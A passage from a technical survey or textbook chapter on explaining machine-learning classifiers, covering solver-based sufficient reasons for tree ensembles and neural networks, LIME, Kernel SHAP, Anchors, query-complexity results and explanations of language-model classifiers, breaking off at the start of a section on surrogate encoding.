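A boosted tree ensemble contains many small decision trees, each of which adds a number to the score of one class. The class with the highest total wins. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, encode such ensembles path by path. Suppose a tree tests W and then, only if W is positive, tests G. With r standing for the tree's contribution, its three paths could become

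- if W and G, then r = 0.6
- if W and not G, then r = −0.1
- if not W, then r = −0.4.

For each class, one more constraint sets the class's score equal to the sum of its trees' contributions. Numeric features need a yes/no variable for each comparison in the trees, such as "age below 40". The encoding has one implication for each leaf, so its size grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so 50 such trees need at most 400 implications.

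The paper illustrates the encoding with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one tree per class and one test per tree:

| Class | Feature tested | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
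| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

For a bear, the value "milk" is a sufficient reason, because 0.3615 is higher than any score another class can reach. A pit viper has a tail, a backbone and venom, and it lacks feathers, fins, milk and legs, so "reptile" wins with 0.0290. If the deletion algorithm removes "venomous" first, the reptile score can fall to −0.0445. This is still above the highest of the other six scores, −0.0537, so "venomous" stays out. The tail then has to stay, because a tailless animal could score 0.0079 as an amphibian. The other five values have to stay too. The resulting reason for "reptile" doesn't include venom, although the only tree for reptiles tests nothing else. If the algorithm removes the tail first, it finds a different reason that includes venom but not the tail.

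We can work this out by hand because each class depends on a different feature. When the trees of several classes test the same features, the classes' highest possible scores may require incompatible feature values. Comparing those scores is then too pessimistic, and a solver has to search for combinations of values that can occur.

For their main experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained ensembles with 50 trees of depth three per class on five datasets about income, loans, credit and reoffending. They used Z3, a solver that combines logic with arithmetic. Depending on the dataset, the average sufficient reason contained from 1.4 of 9 features to 9.0 of 21. With the same encoding, a single solver call can check whether a rule found by Anchors guarantees the decision.

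### Neural networks as inequalities

Binarized neural networks are easy to write as constraints on whole numbers. Their weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. A neuron outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias b is at least 0. A weight times an input is +1 if their signs match and −1 if they don't. If k of the n inputs match their weights, the weighted sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when k is at least C, which is (n − b)/2 rounded up to a whole number. Many networks also rescale the sum before taking its sign, but this only changes C or reverses the comparison.

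Let y be 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. Two inequalities describe the neuron completely:

C·y ≤ k ≤ (C − 1) + (n − C + 1)·y.

The two constraints require k to be between C and n when y = 1, and at most C − 1 when y = 0. Each neuron in a layer needs its own pair, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

A single neuron of this type can compute the admissions decision if it receives W and G twice each. All six weights are +1 and C is 4. If we write a positive feature as 1 and a negative one as 0, then k = 2W + 2G + F + E, and the neuron's inequalities are 4y ≤ k ≤ 3 + 3y. The groups WG, WFE and FEG each bring k to exactly 4. To check whether E and G guarantee admission, we set E = G = 1 and y = 0. The second inequality becomes 2W + F + 3 ≤ 3, and its solution, W = F = 0, is the rejected student from the second row of the deletion table.

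Most networks have real-valued weights and use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted sum v if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues encode a ReLU with two non-negative numbers y and s such that v = y − s, and a yes/no variable z that forces one of them to be 0. The neuron's output is y. For example, if v is 2, then y = 2 and s = 0, and if v is −1, then y = 0 and s = 1. These constraints form a mixed integer linear program (MILP), for which mature commercial solvers exist. The encoding can omit the final step that turns scores into probabilities because that step doesn't change which class has the highest score.

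The yes/no variables make the problem difficult. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to 1,048,576 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a good solver can rule out many of them at once but isn't guaranteed to. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that told two digits apart in 784-pixel images, finding one minimal reason took an average of 53 seconds, and the reason contained 64% of the pixels. No search for a smallest reason finished within an hour.

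The percentage is high partly because the reason must guarantee the same class for any values of the remaining pixels, including values that make the image look like random noise. For tabular data, one can add constraints that exclude impossible instances, but nobody has a short list of constraints that describes all realistic images.

### What a solver can and can't replace

Ignatiev and colleagues say that compilation makes it possible to analyse many explanations together, but they expect computing explanations on demand to scale better. Retraining is also less of a problem when explanations are computed on demand, since writing new constraints takes little time. But the solver has to start again for every decision. At 53 seconds each, 10,000 explanations would take about six days on one machine.

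A solver can still answer some questions about the classifier as a whole. It can check whether the classifier uses a protected feature, or compare the classifier before and after a threshold change, by searching for an instance on which two copies of the encoding disagree. These searches can take exponential time, whereas the corresponding tests are fast on an OBDD.

Counting is harder to replace. A solver could list the students affected by the new threshold one by one, excluding each from later searches, but this would take far too long if there are billions of them. Computing exact precision, fidelity and Shapley scores runs into the same problem.

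You can estimate a count by adding random conditions to the encoding, such as "an even number of W, E and G are positive". On average, each condition removes about half of the solutions. This one keeps four of the six admitted students, so the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8. On a larger problem, you add conditions until the solver can list the remaining solutions, then double their number once for each condition. If you repeat this with new conditions and take the median, the estimate is very likely to be within a chosen percentage of the true count. This helps less with Shapley scores, because small errors in two admission rates can be larger than the difference between the rates.

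Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to find shorter explanations than Shih and colleagues had found with a circuit, but their comparison does not show that solvers produce shorter explanations in general. Both methods are exact, so the difference comes from the classifiers. In Shih and colleagues' Bayesian network classifier, a sufficient reason for labelling one member of Congress a Republican needed at least nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same voting data, and the solver found reasons with three to five votes for the same member. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better than Bayesian networks.

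### Speeding up exact explanations

The time needed to explain a neural network's decisions exactly grows very quickly with the size of the network. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) measured the total time to explain a fixed set of decisions about credit applications. The original MILP method took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. With four such layers it took 6,156 seconds, about 190 times as long for twice as many neurons.

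Their remedy, domain slicing, divides the range of a feature in half and checks each half separately. A set of values guarantees the decision over the whole range exactly when it does so over both halves, so the answer stays exact. Slicing also makes some neurons simpler. In one of their examples, a neuron computes −x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The result can be anything from −0.3 to 0.8, so the solver needs a yes/no variable for the ReLU. In the upper half of x₂'s range, where x₂ is at least 0.35, the result can't be negative, so the variable is unnecessary.

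Slicing three features reduced the explanation time for the credit data from 6,156 to 3,867 seconds, and for a heart disease dataset by 40%. But it slowed explanations for every dataset when the network had only two hidden layers, and for one dataset with 25 features even when it had four. Each additional slice doubles the number of cases to check. The explanations are the same with and without slicing.

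Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, instead try to avoid solver calls. Each time the deletion algorithm removes a value, they first compute a range for every neuron from the ranges of its inputs. If the ranges of the final scores show that no other class can win, the value can stay out without a solver call.

This test is quick but can fail to detect that a class is guaranteed to win. Suppose one class scores a + 1.1 and another scores 2a, with a between 0 and 1. The first class always wins, but its range of 1.1 to 2.1 overlaps the second's range of 0 to 2. When the test is inconclusive, Gomes and colleagues run the solver with the narrower ranges, which can also eliminate some yes/no variables. They report savings of up to 89%, especially on larger networks, and the explanations remain correct and minimal.

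### Guarantees limited to a region

For image classifiers with thousands of neurons, researchers usually weaken the guarantee. They allow each pixel outside the explanation to change by at most a small amount ε, rather than take any value. Tools built to verify that networks resist small disturbances can then check this weaker guarantee.

The meaning of an explanation depends on the region it covers. Students who differ from the all-positive student in at most one feature all get in, so the empty set is a sufficient reason within that group, although it guarantees nothing about other students. Similarly, if a network gives the same class to every image within ε of the original, the explanation needs no pixels.

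*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) combines a limited region with approximate bounds that can release many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately isn't enough, because pixels that can be released alone can't always be released together. For example, any single value of the all-positive student can be dropped, but dropping both E and G would lose the guarantee. FAME therefore sets a limit for every competing class, based on how far it is behind the winning class. It also calculates the most that each released pixel could contribute to closing that gap. A set of pixels can be released together if its total contribution stays within the limit for every class.

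An example in the paper has two competing classes, with budgets of 10 and 20. Releasing pixel A uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, pixel B uses 7 and 4, and pixel C uses 3 and 3. FAME first releases C, which uses at most 30% of either budget, and then A. The totals are now 5 and 11. Releasing B as well would raise the first total to 12, so B stays in the explanation. FAME then recalculates the bounds while limiting how many further pixels may vary at once. This tightens the bounds and often lets FAME release more pixels.

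The results below compare FAME with VeriX+, an earlier tool that uses an exact solver. The images show handwritten digits (ε = 0.05) or traffic signs (ε = 0.01). Sizes are the average number of features in an explanation.

| Network | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ time | FAME size | FAME time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
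| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its bounds, so an exact solver might remove more features. The effect is small on these networks, where running VeriX+ after FAME removed about nine more features from the explanations for the convolutional digit network and fewer than one, on average, from the others. FAME's explanations can still be smaller than those of VeriX+ alone, because a minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest.

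Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME released only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds released an average of 476, leaving 548 in the explanation, and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper reports only 241 released pixels for the full pipeline, which would leave 783. It doesn't explain why this figure is lower, although the pipeline's additional step should only be able to release more pixels.

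Either way, more than half of the image remains. ε was 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range, and the network had been trained to resist disturbances of this size. Guaranteeing the class when the other pixels change this little is an achievement for a network of this depth, but it explains very little about why the network recognised a dog.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, narrow the guarantee further with ViTaX, a method that considers only one alternative class, chosen by the user. For a stop sign, the user might choose a 60 km/h speed limit, since confusing the two would be especially dangerous. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the alternative. It then finds the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, whose pixels can all change by ε without the alternative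 overtaking the original class. If a list is safe, so is every shorter one, so ViTaX can use binary search. With 784 pixels, it needs about ten checks instead of the 784 needed to test the pixels one by one.

This makes ViTaX fast. It took 12 seconds per image on a small digit network and 47 seconds on a traffic-sign network, compared with 700 and 1,536 seconds for VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+. But ViTaX lists features that may change, whereas VeriX computes a sufficient reason, which lists features that must stay fixed. On the digit network, ViTaX's lists averaged 121 pixels, so the guarantee requires the other 663 to stay exactly as they are. Wang and colleagues treat a short list as a sign of a focused explanation, but it also means that the method could certify only a few pixels as safe to change.

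The largest network in the ViTaX experiments has 693,802 parameters and classifies digits. ViTaX took about a minute per image, and its lists averaged 421 pixels when ε was about 0.10 and 91 when ε was about 0.22. For this network it used a different solver, CP-Star, which the ViTaX paper attributes to a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. The guarantee may therefore hold only with high probability, even within the small region and against the single alternative class.

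## The case for explaining from queries alone

Compiling a classifier or encoding it for a solver requires access to its internals. A bank that buys credit scores through an online interface lacks that access, as does an outside auditor who can only submit test cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that explanation methods should treat every classifier as a black box, even when its internals are available, and use only its answers to queries.

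Ribeiro and colleagues were arguing against people who wanted to restrict developers to simple models, but most of their points also apply to exact methods. If the explainer needs only queries, developers can use whatever model is most accurate and replace it later without changing how they explain it. They can also compare two models in the same terms, even if one is a list of rules and the other a neural network. Developers can also fit the explanation to its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050.

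Perhaps the best argument for using queries alone is that the explanation can use features a reader understands. A classifier that judges the sentiment of film reviews may first turn each sentence into a few hundred numbers that mean nothing to a reader. An exact sufficient reason in terms of those numbers would be true but useless to that reader. With queries, one can explain the prediction in terms of words, by deleting or replacing them and seeing whether it changes. For a photograph, one can hide whole patches instead of reasoning about hundreds of separate pixels.

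The running time is also easy to predict, since it is roughly the number of queries multiplied by the time each query takes, however hard the classifier would be to reason about. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations, and that local explanations can be inconsistent with one another because a flexible model may use the same feature differently in different cases.

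### Fitting a linear model to nearby outputs

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It has four steps:

1. Divide the instance into parts that a person understands, such as words or image patches, and create thousands of variants by removing random parts. In an image, "removing" a patch means greying it out.
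2. Run the classifier on each variant.
3. Give each variant z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original instance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most K parts.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the classifier's output, usually a probability, and z′ records which parts are present in z. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Here it is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 variants took under three seconds. Explaining one prediction by Inception, a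 large image network, took about ten minutes.

For the admissions student with all four features positive, removing a part means turning a feature negative. There are only 16 variants, so we can query them all. If the classifier returns 1 for "admit" and 0 for "reject" and every variant has the same weight, the fit is

−0.375 + 0.5W + 0.5G + 0.25F + 0.25E.

Each weight is the difference in admission rates between students with and without the feature. For example, the classifier admits five of the eight students with work experience and one of the eight without it, so the weight for work experience is 0.5. The fitted values are at least 0.625 for the six admitted students and at most 0.375 for the other ten, so admitting students with values above 0.5 reproduces all 16 decisions. If we allow only two features, the fit becomes −0.125 + 0.5W + 0.5G, which with the same cutoff is equivalent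 to the earlier surrogate "admit if W and G".

The four-feature fit works so well because the classifier is naive Bayes. Each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the logarithm of the odds is a sum with one term per feature, and the decision depends on whether this sum reaches a threshold. The fitted weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 : 1, as are the weights of the single neuron that computes the admissions decision, 2W + 2G + F + E ≥ 4. When a linear rule exists, least squares has a good chance of recovering the decision, though it doesn't always succeed.

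Now suppose the university admitted students with exactly one of W and G, a function called exclusive-or. Half of the students with work experience would get in, and so would half of those without it. The same is true of grades, so both weights would be zero and the fit would be 0.5 for everybody. Other weights wouldn't help, because no linear rule is right for more than three of the four combinations of W and G.

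Weighting by distance helps only near the instance. For a rejected student with both features, a fit that gives most weight to small changes would be close to 2 − W − G. It correctly predicts that losing either feature would get the student admitted, but wrongly predicts that a student with neither would also get in. LIME is meant to be accurate only locally, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but the explanation doesn't show where the local region ends.

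The size of the region depends on σ. For the all-positive student in the original example, if each changed feature divides a variant's weight by 3, the fit still reproduces all 16 decisions. If each change divides it by 19, the fit is

0.555 + 0.138W + 0.138G + 0.090F + 0.090E,

which is above 0.5 for every student. The surrogate has then become the uninformative "admit everyone".

Ribeiro and colleagues name two more limits. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The parts chosen for the explanation may also be unable to express the classifier's reason. For example, hiding patches of a photograph won't reveal that a model labels it "retro" because it is sepia-toned. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the sampled variants and showing the estimate to the user.

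Even a rough explanation, with no guarantee covering every possible image, can reveal a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

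A classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

### Choosing weights that give Shapley scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They ask for three properties:

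- *Local accuracy*: the constant and the numbers add up to the classifier's output for the explained instance.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the instance gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its number doesn't fall.

Only Shapley scores, the averages over random orders described earlier, have all three, and LIME's weights generally don't. In the unweighted admissions fit, for example, the constant and the four weights add up to 1.125, but the classifier outputs 1 for the all-positive student.

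Kernel SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee propose, keeps LIME's regression but replaces its distance weights. If there are M features and a subset keeps k of them, its weight is

(M − 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)].

For the admissions classifier, the regression fits the average decision for each subset, with the missing features drawn uniformly:

| Features kept | Average decision | Weight of each subset |
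|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | infinite |
| W or G | 0.625 | 1/4 |
| F or E | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| W and G | 1 | 1/8 |
| any other pair | 0.75 | 1/8 |
| any three | 1 | 1/4 |
| all four | 1 | infinite |

The infinite weights make the fit exact for the empty and full sets, which guarantees local accuracy. Solving the regression gives 0.198 each for W and G and 0.115 each for F and E, the same scores as the circuit algorithm. The weights are symmetric, so a subset that keeps only one feature counts as much as one that drops only one. So although Kernel SHAP explains a single instance, it doesn't favour variants close to that instance, unlike LIME.

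Running the regression on all subsets of M features takes time proportional to 2^M + M³. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so Kernel SHAP has to sample them. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer queries than earlier sampling methods to estimate the scores with similar accuracy.

They also asked people to divide credit in two simple stories. In one, 30 participants explained a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom gets a Shapley score of 1. Participants' answers matched Shapley scores much more closely than LIME's. But a fair division of credit doesn't predict what a change would do. Curing one of this patient's symptoms would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, which nobody could infer from two positive Shapley scores.

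Someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two common choices. With the known features fixed, one can draw the missing ones from the whole population or only from people who share the known features. The results agree in general only if the features are independent.

The difference can be large. If applicants follow the naive Bayes model's own probabilities, 29.7% of them get in. Making every applicant a first-time applicant and leaving the other features alone would raise this rate to 31.5%. Among actual first-time applicants, the rate is 59.1%, because they are also more likely to have work experience and good grades. Being a first-time applicant therefore adds either about 2 or about 29 percentage points when we reveal it first. Lundberg and Lee define their scores with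 the second method but usually approximate them with the first. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report these assumptions with the scores.

### Searching for a precise rule

LIME doesn't specify which inputs its weights apply to. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the word "not" contributes to a positive prediction, and a reader might wrongly expect the same in "This movie is not very good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) therefore replaced the linear model with a rule that applies only to inputs meeting its conditions, for example "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive".

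Anchors searches for a rule whose precision on the sampled variants is at least 0.95. It selects the qualifying rule with the highest coverage, which is the share of all variants that match the rule.

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one feature value at a time. If all 16 students are equally likely, then to explain the all-positive student it first compares W and G, each with a precision of 62.5%, and F and E, each with 50%. If it picks W, adding F or E would give 75%, but adding G gives 100%, so the search stops at WG. This happens to be a sufficient reason, but Anchors can establish only that the precision is very probably above its target.

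Anchors estimates each candidate's precision by querying the classifier. Sampling every candidate equally would waste queries on poor ones, so Anchors treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for every candidate. In each round it samples from the candidate with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops once the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a chosen tolerance, here 0.1, above the first's lower bound. Anchors then keeps sampling the selected candidate until it can determine with enough confidence whether its precision reaches 0.95.

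A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad early choice, so Anchors keeps the ten best candidates at each step. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described an earlier version that looked for the shortest rule above the target rather than the one with the highest coverage. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) instead fixes the maximum number of features and minimises the error.

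The precision depends on where the variants come from. Take the student with work experience, a first application and a pass in the exam but poor grades, whom the classifier narrowly admits. If the precision target is 0.90 and the samples follow the naive Bayes model's probabilities, Anchors could return "work experience and first-time applicant", which has a precision of 93.4%. But 91% of the students who match this rule have good grades. Among those with poor grades, like this student, the classifier admits only 23%. The usual target of 0.95 would rule out this rule and lead to the correct reason, WFE.

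Anchors can also return long rules when a decision is close. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The rule for this prediction contains nine of the person's 12 feature values. Ribeiro and colleagues say a LIME explanation may be more informative in such cases, although users may apply it too widely.

### What people could predict from the explanations

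Ribeiro and colleagues tested both methods on 26people who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The participants had to predict what a classifier would do on new instances, and could answer "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. Two classifiers used tabular data, one to predict income and the other to predict whether released prisoners would be rearrested. A third system answered questions about images, and the participants worked with two images.

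For the tabular data, each participant first looked at ten predictions without explanations and guessed the classifier's output on ten random instances. They guessed ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. They then did the same for the other classifier with the other explanation method. For the images, they answered 20 questions before and 20 after the explanations, again switching methods between images. About 13 people therefore used each method on each task. The results after one explanation were:

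| Task | Explanation | Predictions attempted | Correct when attempted | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| Income | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| Income | Anchors | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| Rearrest | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest | Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |
| Image 1 | none | 39.8% | 61.5% | 18.7 |
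| Image 1 | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Image 1 | Anchors | 31.9% | 93.0% | 5.4 |
| Image 2 | none | 30.8% | 68.4% | 13.9 |
| Image 2 | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 11.1 |
| Image 2 | Anchors | 27.3% | 98.9% | 3.7 |

People who saw a rule were faster and rarely wrong, largely because they didn't guess when the rule didn't apply, so they attempted far fewer predictions. On the income task, LIME users were right on 61% of all instances and wrong on 28%, while Anchors users were right on 43% and wrong on none. Which result is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

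Anchors didn't do better on every measure. On the rearrest task, LIME users were as precise as Anchors users after one explanation and attempted more than twice as many predictions. After a second explanation, LIME users' precision on that task fell to 72.9%, compared with 95.8% for Anchors users. On the income task, LIME users were then slightly more precise, at 89.9% compared with 87.4%. With 13 people per method, some of this variation is probably chance. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred Anchors.

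### What samples can and can't establish

Sampling compares best with exact methods when estimating the precision of a rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from n independent samples is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²), so about 740 samples are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the model. Exact methods have to count inputs, which is often infeasible. The same bound applies to estimates of a surrogate's fidelity.

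A sample can't show that a rule has no exceptions. If 740 random inputs that match a rule all get the explained class, we can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 99.6%. Proving 100% precision from queries alone may require trying every match. Suppose a classifier has 30 yes/no features and we want to certify that five of them fix the decision. The other 25 features can take 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 combinations of values. Even if all but one of these have been queried and gave the same class, the classifier could still give a different class on the last. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take more than nine hours. With 50 features, it would take over a thousand years.

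Knowing something about the classifier's structure can greatly reduce this number. If the classifier is monotone, the deletion algorithm from the previous section needs only one query per feature. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method that moves through the instances by changing one feature at a time can do substantially better. It also gives a different method whose number of queries grows as k⁸ log n, where n is the number of features and every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features. For k = 5, k⁸ is 390,625, so this method makes sense only if n is huge. According to *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022), Gupta and Manoj have since found a method for monotone functions with the optimal number of queries.

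For classifiers that aren't monotone, it helps to know that every decision has a short reason. Suppose every decision has a reason of at most five features, and someone proposes a set of values that doesn't guarantee the decision. Some instance matching those values then gets another class, and that decision has its own short reason. Every match that shares the values in that reason also gets the other class, so at least 1 in 32 matches is an exception. A sample of 95 random matches would include an exception with 95% probability, so we could reject the false reason with 95 queries instead of up to 33,554,432.

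The number of queries required still grows exponentially with k. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary functions, any method for finding such reasons needs on the order of 2^k queries. Someone who has only an interface usually can't confirm that the classifier is monotone or that all its decisions have short reasons, because a single exception could be anywhere. They would have to learn this from the developer or assume it.

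### Short explanations with a guarantee

Anchors controls precision, but it doesn't guarantee a short rule. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) give the example of a classifier that computes the exclusive-or of two features among many. Those two features determine every decision, but fixing just one of them leaves the precision at 50%, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. Precision therefore doesn't distinguish either of the two from the irrelevant features at first, and Anchors may add every irrelevant feature before them. Similar examples cause the same problem for the version that keeps ten candidates.

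Their own algorithm instead selects features by *noise sensitivity*, the chance that the decision changes when each feature of a random instance is redrawn with a small probability. At each step, the algorithm finds the feature whose value, once known, would reduce the noise sensitivity most on average, and fixes it to its value in the instance being explained. If the probability of redrawing a feature is 0.1, the noise sensitivity of the exclusive-or is 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features reduces it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm picks a relevant feature at the first step.

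Repeating this for every possible instance would build a decision tree that approximates the whole classifier. The tree could be enormous, but explaining one instance requires only the path that instance follows. Blanc and colleagues call this learning the tree *implicitly*. All the explanations come from the same tree, so they are consistent with one another, which separate LIME explanations may not be.

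For at least a fraction 1 − δ of instances, the explanation is guaranteed to have a precision of at least 1 − ε. Its length is bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average length of the shortest sufficient reason over all instances. For the admissions classifier, this average is 2.125, since 14 of the 16 students have a shortest reason with two features and the other two need three. The length bound doesn't depend on the total number of features, but the number of queries is polynomial in that total.

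An explanation's precision and the share of instances for which the method works are both calculated over uniformly random instances. Precision therefore counts every combination of the features outside the explanation equally, however unrealistic, and the method's failures could be concentrated among real applicants. The algorithm can detect these failures because it tests each explanation on fresh samples and returns nothing if the explanation isn't precise enough.

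The polynomial is also very large. One step of the proof bounds the depth of a suitable tree by an expression that contains 1/(εδ)⁹. If ε and δ are both 0.05, this factor alone is about 2.6 × 10²³, far more than the number of features in any classifier. The theorem shows that short and precise explanations don't have to become longer as features are added, but its limit on the length of any particular explanation is too large to be useful.

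Blanc and colleagues point out that a small error can be worth accepting even when exact reasoning is possible. For some classifiers, 99% of the instances that share a single feature value get the same decision, while the only exact sufficient reason contains every feature, and most people would learn more from the single value.

### Querying a language model

Large language models are probably the clearest case for explaining from queries. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small one from 2024, has about eight billion parameters, over 11,000 times as many as the largest network in the ViTaX experiments. Users can't see the parameters of many commercial models.

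But each query to such a model is slow or costs money, and Anchors needs many queries. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how long it takes to explain a single prediction. The average was 0.23 seconds for a neural network that predicts income and 513 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes, for Llama 3 8B judging whether short film reviews were positive.

MAnchors reduces this time by reusing earlier work. Whenever it explains a review from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. To explain a similar review later, it replaces the words in the stored rule with the closest words in the new review. For example, "best" may become "nice". The search then continues from this rule instead of the empty rule, until the precision reaches 0.95.

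For Llama 3 8B, MAnchors needed 87% fewer samples and took 59 seconds per explanation. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, and their coverage fell from 10% to 9%. For Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the time fell from 270 to 59 seconds on one dataset and from 259 to 89 seconds on another. Explaining most other classifiers became about twice as fast.

These rules have a weaker statistical guarantee than those in the original Anchors paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues allowed a 5% chance that a rule's true precision was below the target. Yu and colleagues set this parameter to 0.6, which they describe as the default, so by their own definition a rule has to meet the target with only 40% confidence.

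The experiments also use language models as ordinary classifiers with a few fixed labels. To explain a model that writes free text, someone first has to choose a question about its output that has a definite answer. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a translation system by asking which English words led it to use "esta" rather than "este" or "isso" for "this" in Portuguese. The resulting rules included the noun that "this" referred to, whose gender determines the correct translation. These rules explained only why one word appeared, and Ribeiro and colleagues left explaining a whole output to future work.

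## The case for encoding a local surrogate when the whole model is too large

Anchors returns one rule per search, and LIME returns one set of weights. Given an encoding, a solver can instead list all the sufficient reasons for a decision and all the minimal changes that would overturn it. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) is designed to produce such lists for any classifier. It encodes the whole classifier if the encoding is of manageable size. Otherwise, it trains a random forest to imitate the classifier near the instance and encodes the forest. Boumazouza later led the work on FAME, which reasons about the actual network rather than a surrogate, but only within a small region.

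The group had first tried encoding whole classifiers, in work they presented in 2020. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022), in *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, compiled naive Bayes classifiers into OBDDs, then converted each OBDD to CNF by writing one clause for every path that ends in rejection. The averages grew quickly:

| Features | OBDD nodes | CNF clauses | Time to write the CNF |
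|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 64 | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 1,020 | 27,122 | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 8,626 | 684,847 | 91 hours |

This is weak evidence that 25 features are too many for exact methods. An OBDD with 8,626 nodes is small, and one can compute complete reasons on it in linear time. The trouble came from doing the conversion without adding new variables. With one extra variable per node, a few clauses per node would have been enough. A computer could also run a naive Bayes classifier on all 33,554,432 possible instances in far less than 91 hours. The case for a surrogate is stronger for large neural networks and for classifiers that outsiders can only query.

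### From neighbours to clauses

The surrogate method begins much like LIME:

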